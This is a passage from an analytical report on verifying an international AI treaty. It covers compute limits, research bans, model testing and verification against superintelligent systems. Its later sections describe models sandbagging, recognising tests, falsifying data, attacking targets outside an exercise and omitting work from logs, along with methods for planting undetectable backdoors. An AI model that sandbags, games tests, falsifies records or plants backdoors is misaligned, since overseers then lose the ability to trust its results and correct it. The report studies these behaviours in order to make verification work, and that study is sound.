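If methods improve at the faster rate, a legal training run in the fifth year would produce a model as capable as one from an earlier run that broke even the 10^27 FLOP limits of Miotti and colleagues and of Aguirre. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but after 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 at the faster one, it would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which MIRI's draft requires no notice. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that can stay unregistered, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed. After five years of improvements in methods, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in a week at the slower rate, or in six hours at the faster one.

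These rates may be too high for a world with a cap, because many improvements help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold to past innovations, but only 2.6-fold of it to those that help equally at every scale. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the run. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If training above 10^24 FLOP were banned, developers would miss some of that gain.

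Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency using small runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed limit on computing power would still, after five years, allow training that would have needed 24 times as much computing power when the limit was set.

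### A sudden change in the loss curve

Progress may also speed up without warning. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend show loss falling between four and ten times as fast.

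This does not mean that the compute needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast. Loss depends on compute and data as well as methods, and a cap would rule out any part of the improvement that came from larger runs. The forum comment *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute almost at once.

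Loss also doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Conversely, Techkoll reports that two such indices show no change in trend to match the sudden fall in loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic that shows the speed-up less clearly.

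The finding weakens any plan to lower a compute limit on a fixed schedule. A treaty that cut its limit to a third every year could fall behind within months, so its technical body would need the power to change the limit quickly and enough information to know when. If gw is right, improvements can also build up for years before they show in any model, and a state could save them up on purpose.

### Eight chips and tens of thousands of people

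To slow the erosion, states would have to slow the research that causes it. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how anyone could check compliance with such restrictions.

The most discouraging evidence comes from a 2025 study by Barnett, which Scher cites. It traced the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 and could perform 10^21 FLOP in four days. MIRI's draft lets anyone own twice that many without registration, and a search could only find much larger data centres. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate all clusters this small.

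But the other half of the innovations took more compute, and practitioners report that many ideas that work well in small experiments, such as those on eight chips, fail in large ones. A secret group without a large cluster would therefore have no good way to tell which of its candidate ideas matter. To find out, it would need more chips, which are easier to detect.

Researchers are also scarce. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number relevant to frontier AI. The figure ranges from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer.

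A ban could slow research a lot even if the verifier missed some violations, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its pace, five years would bring half a year's improvement. At the six-fold annual rate, the limit would loosen about 2.4-fold over those five years instead of 7,800-fold. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers would pick the best ideas first, and its own courts would not deter a government running a secret programme.

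### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and orders each group by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. A few, such as educating researchers about the rules, make violations less likely but do not detect them.

| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Small, loyal groups |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Work done elsewhere |
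| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Models that already exist |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. That scheme funds its rewards from penalties, but a government caught with a secret laboratory might not pay any, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher would also offer asylum to informants' families, so that a state could not keep its researchers quiet by threatening their relatives.

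Inspectors can interview researchers without waiting for anyone to come forward. If 30,000 researchers each had a half-day interview once a year, about 75 full-time interviewers could conduct them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Regular interviews would also show which researchers had gone missing, and Barnett points out that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. However, researchers might move to a country that refuses to take part.

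The interviewers would still have to recognise a lie. Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 work on a covert project, and that a lie detector catches 80 per cent of liars but also flags 5 per cent of honest people. It would flag 24 liars and about 1,500 honest people. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable even for screening intelligence staff. Scher would use such weak signals only to decide where to investigate further.

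### Watching the known laboratories

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could still run existing models under the treaty, and their staff would keep the skills to build better ones. Scher would station full-time auditors inside these companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Auditors at power plants know what normal operation looks like, but those at AI companies would have to judge whether a few lines of code contain a new idea. They would also see valuable secrets.

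AI-assisted code review could reduce both problems. An AI system would read all the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations. For example, it might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the program. The inspectors would need proof that every file had been reviewed, and they would have to trust the AI reviewer. A researcher could also do the forbidden work on a private laptop, so Scher's list includes monitoring software on work devices and, as a last resort, secure rooms where personal devices are banned.

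Reviewing training runs on declared chips would make secret discoveries less useful. A group might find a better method on eight hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit that method. If all large clusters are supervised, inspectors can compare the code for each run with the methods known when the agreement began. This works well when the limit on training is high, but much less well under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a hidden site with a hundred chips could run the new method on its own.

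Finally, the verifier could test new models for unexplained gains. If compute and research are both frozen, models should stop improving, so a better one suggests that somebody broke the rules. Ho and colleagues built a scale of model ability, on which the most capable models have gained about 0.55 points a year. Better methods alone would account for roughly 0.3 of those points. In their simulations, the scale usually revealed a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations with no speed-up.

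An honest company can also raise its score by letting an existing model work longer on each question, so the tests would have to fix the amount of computing used per answer. A covert project would not submit its model. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

### When the researcher is a program

Much of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project now needs both chips and experts, but with a capable enough model it would need only chips. There would then be no recruits whose absence others might notice, no staff to interview, and hardly anyone to inform on the project.

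Copies of such a model would be very hard to find. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models fit in about one terabyte. Nobody can prove they have deleted every copy either, since ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

On declared chips, though, an AI doing research is easier to monitor than a human researcher. Inspectors could have all its instructions and output screened for forbidden work, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person that closely. Users might disguise the work, so a stricter rule would let chips run only models from an approved list. Both checks fail on hidden chips. Because running a model takes so few chips, Scher thinks screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

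It would be safer to stop such models from being built. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These rules would come too late for models that can already do the work. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so each month without an agreement may add to the number of permitted models that can help to break it.

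How much a hidden AI researcher could achieve depends on whether ideas or experiments hold research back, and no public evidence settles this. If experiments are the bottleneck, a thousand AI researchers sharing eight chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. If good ideas are the bottleneck, the same eight chips could be enough to undermine a compute limit.

### Who decides what is forbidden?

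Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban. This is a serious weakness, because nobody can judge the drawbacks of a ban without knowing what it covers. A statistician might find a faster way to train models that read X-rays, and the same method might work for a general-purpose model. A ban that covered only new algorithms would also miss much of the progress, since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed over three times as much as better models. But a rule against better data is even harder to write. Scher mentions limits on AI-generated text or on the subjects that the data may cover.

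One answer is to have researchers at high risk of doing forbidden work register their plans and get a ruling before they start. Honest researchers would then know whether their work was allowed, and anyone who did forbidden work would either have received permission by mistake or have bypassed the review. However, the reviewers would have wide discretion, and Scher concedes that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult.

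Scher would also have inspectors review some papers before publication, which conflicts with academic freedom. There are precedents in American law, which treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default and, under a 1951 act, lets the government block the publication of patent applications that might harm national security. But few academics ever wanted to publish a bomb design, whereas computer scientists routinely share their methods and code. The intrusion is easier to defend if it affects tens of thousands of specialists rather than every software engineer.

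Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression. A government could label a critic a high-risk researcher and read everything on their computer. Scher's safeguards include automated reviews that pass only suspicious cases to a human, and search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. These safeguards would help most in countries whose courts can already restrain the police. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

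Dropping the research ban would not remove the need for surveillance, though. If methods kept improving, the parties would have to lower the compute limit and supervise ever smaller clusters. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if this continues, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

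## Can tests show that a rival's model is not dangerous?

Limits on compute and research will not stop every dangerous model, so states may also want to test each other's finished models. To rely on a good result, a verifier needs evidence that the prover uses the model it submitted, that the testers ran the test properly, and that the score reflects what the model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats confirming the model's identity and securing the test as fairly narrow technical problems, but measuring what a model can do is a much longer scientific project.

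### The right model, tested properly

The verifier can identify a model by recording the hash of its weights during the test. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, then recalculates the hash whenever the prover loads the model for ordinary use. If the hashes match, the weights are the same. The hash should also cover the code that runs the model.

Even then, some answers may come from another model. When independent testers tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a safety filter sent some of their requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Anthropic was not trying to deceive anyone, but a prover could use the same arrangement to answer test questions with a weaker model. The verifier therefore has to check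 which model handled each request, for instance by rerunning a sample of the requests.

Developers also often change a model between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one. But a very small amount of further training can greatly change a model's score, so certifying only the exact version tested would be safer.

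During the test, the prover wants to hide its weights, and the verifier wants to hide its questions, since a prover who knew them could train the model to get them wrong. A trusted execution environment could protect both by releasing only the scores. If the hardware is not secure enough, inspectors could watch the prover's staff run the tests, but this would put the prover's secrets at greater risk. If the prover sells access to the model, the verifier can also repeat the test later as a customer and compare the results.

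None of this reveals a stronger model that the prover never submits, though intelligence agencies might notice its economic or military effects.

### What a low score leaves open

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that the testers did not draw the ability out, a process called elicitation. Someone else might succeed with better prompts, more time, further training, or tools such as a web browser.

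In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found that most of the post-training improvements they studied helped as much on relevant tasks as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Any further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, might therefore pass its test and, much later, be improved to match one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on some tasks.

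AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, according to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* from March 2026. The *Summary* adds that an agreement that slowed progress might let evaluators catch up. The original paper warns, however, that it may be impossible to prove that tests have adequately drawn out the abilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

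### Low scores on purpose

Getting a model to show its full abilities is even harder if its developer wants a low score or if the model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that would help it reach a long-term goal.

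The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest to find out whether testers can catch sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the testers.

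The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

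Further training worked much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes raised an honest model's score too, so a rise did not prove that the model had been sandbagging. But a verifier who wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

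This is encouraging, but the contest was small and the sandbaggers may have been unusually easy to fix. They followed a rule that people had trained into them, whereas a model pursuing its own goals might resist retraining. Training on different tests did not work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing requests. The method also needs someone who can write correct answers to train the model on, and the verifier may have no such person if the worry is that the model could design a weapon beyond human expertise.

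Another way to look for sandbagging is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, found that Astra could sandbag on request without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch it. Astra can also control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time in passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

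Astra did these things because OpenAI told it to, so this does not show that it would sandbag without being told. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging, although the model was among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Under a treaty, however, a dishonest prover could tell its model to sandbag.

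### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from AISI, asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or real use. It had to assume that the models answered honestly. Other researchers look for signs of awareness without asking the model. Some read the model's reasoning, while Anthropic also examines its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2.

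| Source | Method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Asked 12 models to tell tests from real use | 413 test and 333 real transcripts | Ranked 76–89% of test-and-real pairs correctly; guessing would give 50% |
| Apollo Research, for OpenAI | Read Astra's reasoning during tests for deception and sabotage | Six test environments | Astra mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% at maximum effort |
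| OpenAI | Read Astra's reasoning in simulations based on real coding tasks | 54,218 tasks | Signs of awareness in 9.6% |
| Anthropic, reported by cheema | Looked for internal signs that awareness had shaped a choice | Automated audit transcripts | Found in 43% |

These figures measure different things, but newer models generally show more awareness. In each commercial family that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was best at spotting tests. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43 per cent, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. OpenAI's simulations suggest that realistic tests help but don't solve the problem. Signs of awareness appeared in only 0.76 per cent of the original conversations.

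Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. True and false descriptions of the purpose shifted its performance in opposite directions.

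peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a different pattern in a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line, which called the task part of a benchmark of AI behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with a fall from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. Still, it suggests that a verifier can't assume a new model will react to tests as its predecessor did. It would help if developers reported the size of the effect. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so nobody can use the 43 per cent figure to correct the test results.

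Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in simulated repeats of the test that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

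Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo Research said low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and the testing period lasted only three days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because a model appeared to recognise the test. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that much better behaviour in future models could increase its concern, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

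Detecting rare behaviour also requires many trials. If Apollo had run the data task only 100 times with Astra, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. When a model behaves well in all of 500 independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.6 per cent of such situations. But if the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, only about 50 trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to 6 per cent.

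The wording of a test can also change its result. AISI gave Astra difficult, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 trials. When the rules forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A prover who could choose the wording could make a model look much safer than it is in ordinary use.

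### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. One of their tools is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in that activity associated with, say, deception. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, probes were more useful than reading the models' answers, but double negatives caused the probes to give false alarms.

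Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This may be the most useful application of interpretability for a verifier now, because it makes ordinary tests more informative. The testing program could make the adjustment without showing the weights to anyone. But the verifier would have to find the right pattern of activity in an unfamiliar model, and a prover who knew the method might train the model to resist it.

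Developers have doubts even with full access to their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A foreign inspector with a few weeks of supervised access is unlikely to be more certain.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

A dishonest developer might also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets anyone who knows it change the model's behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect.

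Their first construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the developer wants. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no practical chance of finding even one input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also depends on. Someone who could read the weights and code might find the added check.

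Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models trained with "random Fourier features", in which the developer draws random numbers and then trains only the final layer. A dishonest developer draws numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Knowing the pattern, the developer can change the model's answer by altering the input slightly. Detecting the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

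Nobody has proved the second result for the large language models that a treaty would cover, but it does show that inspecting a model's weights can't be guaranteed to reveal every backdoor. Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a network that gives the same answers as the original but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. However, inspectors would have reason to suspect a model that couldn't learn.

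It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use the fact that some calculations have a predictable structure. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of giving the model the suspicious input x, the user picks a random r, asks for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts one from the other. Neither input is likely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with different values of r and combining the results makes the answer more reliable.

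The method works only if the correct answers are close to a linear function or have certain other mathematical structures, and there is no reason to expect this of answers to open-ended questions. It is also meant for a user who wants the backdoor gone. A rival that planted one would run the model without the protection, unless the verifier controlled every machine that used it.

### What a mathematical proof could cover

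A proof that a model is safe would avoid the weaknesses of testing, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits this approach. The theorem shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. If such a procedure existed, it could also be used to determine whether any harmless program P ever finishes. One could write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, does the forbidden thing, then use the procedure to check the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for all programs.

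The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove that a program which only adds two numbers never sends an email. Proofs about neural networks are harder, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several safety properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons.

A language model with fixed weights and a maximum length for its inputs and answers is a finite system, so in principle one could check every case. In practice there are too many, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 can form about 10^53 different inputs. A proof would also need an exact definition of a dangerous answer, which is hard to give because the same chemistry advice can help a student or a poisoner. For now, proofs are more useful for the software around a model, for instance to show that this software gives the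 model no internet access.

### What a certificate could say, and for how long

A verifier could reasonably certify that a model with a given hash scored below a certain level on named tests, with specified tools and a fixed amount of computing per answer. The certificate should also give the score after testers tried to raise it with further training, and how much time and access they had. It would be most convincing for a model that stayed far below the danger level after that training, especially if other evidence showed that its original training run was small. A score just below the limit would be much weaker evidence, because modestly better elicitation could raise it above the limit.

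Behavioural tests would let the verifier certify only how often the model misbehaved during them and how often it seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The verifier could not certify that the model has no backdoor or that it will behave well in every situation.

Such a certificate should lapse as soon as the prover changes the weights, adds tools or allows more computing per answer. At the current pace this would happen often, since Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and had released Mythos 5.2 by 11 November. Even an unchanged model would need another test every few months, and sooner if someone found a better way to draw out its abilities. Knowledge about how models react to tests can go out of date even faster. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested.

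Unlike a certificate that a model passed its tests, a convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability doesn't need to be renewed while the weights stay the same. If someone steals or publishes the weights of a certified model, the certificate loses most of its value, because anyone who has them can add training and tools that the testers never tried.

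## Can verification be trusted when the system checked may outthink the checkers?

Testing a model works only if the testers can set a test that the model can't see through. A superintelligent system would, by definition, be better at seeing through tests than people are at setting them. Some things about such a system could still be verified, but some of the checks that governments might most want to use would not be reliable.

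### The sceptical argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A verifier learns about a system only from evidence, such as test results, logs and sensor readings.
2. A sufficiently capable system can predict which evidence will reassure the verifier.
3. The system can shape all of that evidence, so reassurance is equally likely whether it is safe or not.
4. Therefore the verifier learns nothing from being reassured.

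If a dangerous system is as likely as a safe one to pass every test, then by Bayes' rule a verifier who gave the system a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous would still give it 20 per cent after a thousand clean tests.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but some evidence predates the system. A model trained in 2029 can't have influenced records of how many chips a factory shipped in 2026, unless somebody altered them later. A verifier can also act without knowing the system's intentions, for instance by having inspectors disconnect it.

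The second premise is plausible, since both parties to a treaty would know its procedures in detail. But if inspectors roll physical dice to decide which records to rerun, even a perfect understanding of the procedures and the inspectors would not reveal which records they will pick. The system would therefore have to make every false record convincing. Whether it could do so depends on how much of the evidence it can shape.

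The third premise is the weak one. Suppose a hall contains 10,000 AI chips, and inspectors from both sides can see that its power cables are disconnected. Chips without power can't compute, so no AI system is running in the hall to influence what the inspectors see. The inspectors might still overlook a battery or a second cable, or mistake dummy servers for real ones. But these are ordinary tricks that require people and equipment, and inspectors can look for them with a torch and a thermometer. Checking this hall also can't rule out that a copy of the model is running elsewhere.

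Most evidence about an AI system falls between physical facts it can't influence, such as a chip being unplugged, and its own answers, which it controls. Suppose a dangerous system manages to look safe in 90 per cent of checks, while a safe one always does. If the verifier initially puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 20 per cent, one clean check lowers it only to 18 per cent. Ten clean checks would lower it to 8 per cent if they were independent, but a system that planned its responses to all ten could pass or fail them together, so ten clean checks might be little better evidence than one. Scepticism about verification is therefore justified for behavioural tests of a very capable system, but mostly unjustified for physical checks that the system can't influence.

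### When the prover is mistaken

A government can also give a false assurance in good faith because its own AI system has deceived it. For example, if AI agents scheduled the work in its data centres and wrote the logs, they could omit some of that work from the logs, and officials would then sign a false declaration.

This undermines the human sources that work best against covert projects. There would be no whistleblower, because nobody would know the secret. A perfect lie detector would show only that the officials believed what they said. Scher suggests asking at least five employees from different divisions to attest that no forbidden research is under way, which makes a conspiracy harder. But if all five rely on the same logs, any error in those logs will mislead them all.

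A government deceived by its own AI systems wants the truth as much as the verifier does, so it has good reason to welcome instruments that those systems don't operate. If the logs account for 80 megawatts and a separate meter shows 90, the unexplained 10 megawatts could power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cause may be a faulty cooling plant, but both sides would want to find out. They should compare the declaration with physical measurements even when neither suspects the other of lying.

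### Whom does the verifier have to trust?

Many instruments run on software, and someone may have tampered with it in a way that reading the source code would not reveal. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into the machine code a computer runs.

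Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a second valid password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice the code that does this, so a second trick makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete them from the source code, and every new compiler will still contain them because an infected compiler built it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

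Experts from both sides of a treaty could approve every line of a network tap's source code and still install a device that leaks secrets.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's tricks, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The output of this second compilation should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If the suspect contains the tricks and the second compiler doesn't, the two will differ. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated conditions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate trap, which the test exposed.

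The second compiler can be untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it has no trap that matches the first one's. Rivalry helps, because an American and a Chinese team are unlikely to plant the same trap. But the compilers might share one if the same AI system helped write both. An old compiler would be safer, since a copy archived in 2005 can't contain a trap designed by a system built decades later.

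Wheeler's method can't certify an AI model. At best, repeating a training run exactly would show that the model came from the declared code and data, but not that it was safe. The tester also has to trust the computer that makes the comparison, so parts without any software are especially valuable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design that places "the root of trust in physics" and uses optical splitters to let each side watch the other's processor.

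### Inspectors that are themselves AI

People can't read all the code and records that a large AI company produces, so AI systems would probably do much of the reviewing. Scher points out that these systems would have to be competent and hard to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their instructions). They must also not try to sabotage the verification. This raises the original problem again, because the verifier would have to know that one capable model was honest before using it to check another.

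If the United States trained the reviewer, China might fear that it would overlook American violations or pass on Chinese secrets. Examining the reviewer's weights would not rule this out, since a developer can hide a backdoor in them. If both sides had a copy of the reviewer, a prover could privately test thousands of versions of a forbidden program until one got past it.

The parties can prevent this by acting in a set order. The prover first gives the verifier a hash of its code. The verifier then supplies a reviewer that the prover has never seen, and the reviewer examines the code only inside a sealed facility. To protect the prover's secrets, the reviewer could answer only yes or no for each file. The answers for 10,000 files would total 1.25 kilobytes, far too little to leak a large program, although a malicious reviewer could still leak a short secret.

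Each side might also bring its own AI reviewer and have people examine any file that either reviewer flags. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of violations independently, both will miss only 1 per cent. But leading models are trained on much of the same public text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. If half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss more than 5 per cent. The parties could measure the overlap by planting known violations, but the test would not cover violations that nobody had thought to plant.

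Using AI to find problems is safer than using it to confirm that there are none. If an AI reviewer points to a suspicious line of code, a person can read that line and reject a false accusation. But if the reviewer clears a million lines, nobody can check its answer without repeating the work. A mathematical proof avoids this difficulty because a small, simple program can check every step, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

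### Does AI help to hide or to find?

Such proofs now take much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Anthropic's article, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. The software in meters, taps and auditing computers could be verified in the same way.

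A proof covers only the property someone has written down. One of Anthropic's results shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. For a network tap, the parties would also need a proof that the software sends nothing except the agreed hashes, and separate checks that the hardware runs the software correctly.

Somebody must also confirm that the formal statement means what the treaty means. When Anthropic published four papers on cryptography in November, AI models compared the formal statements with the papers, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). For a treaty, people from both sides should make this comparison themselves, which is manageable because the statements are usually much shorter than the proofs.

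The same mathematical ability can help an attacker. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model took about 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The weakness lets an attacker find a secret key in the smallest test version in about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, or 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process. If chips had already been using HAWK to sign their reports, a state that found the weakness in secret could have forged those reports.

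Nuclear proliferation offers a rough model of the wider contest. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, define the hider's relative advantage as

advantage(t) = P(t) − D(t)

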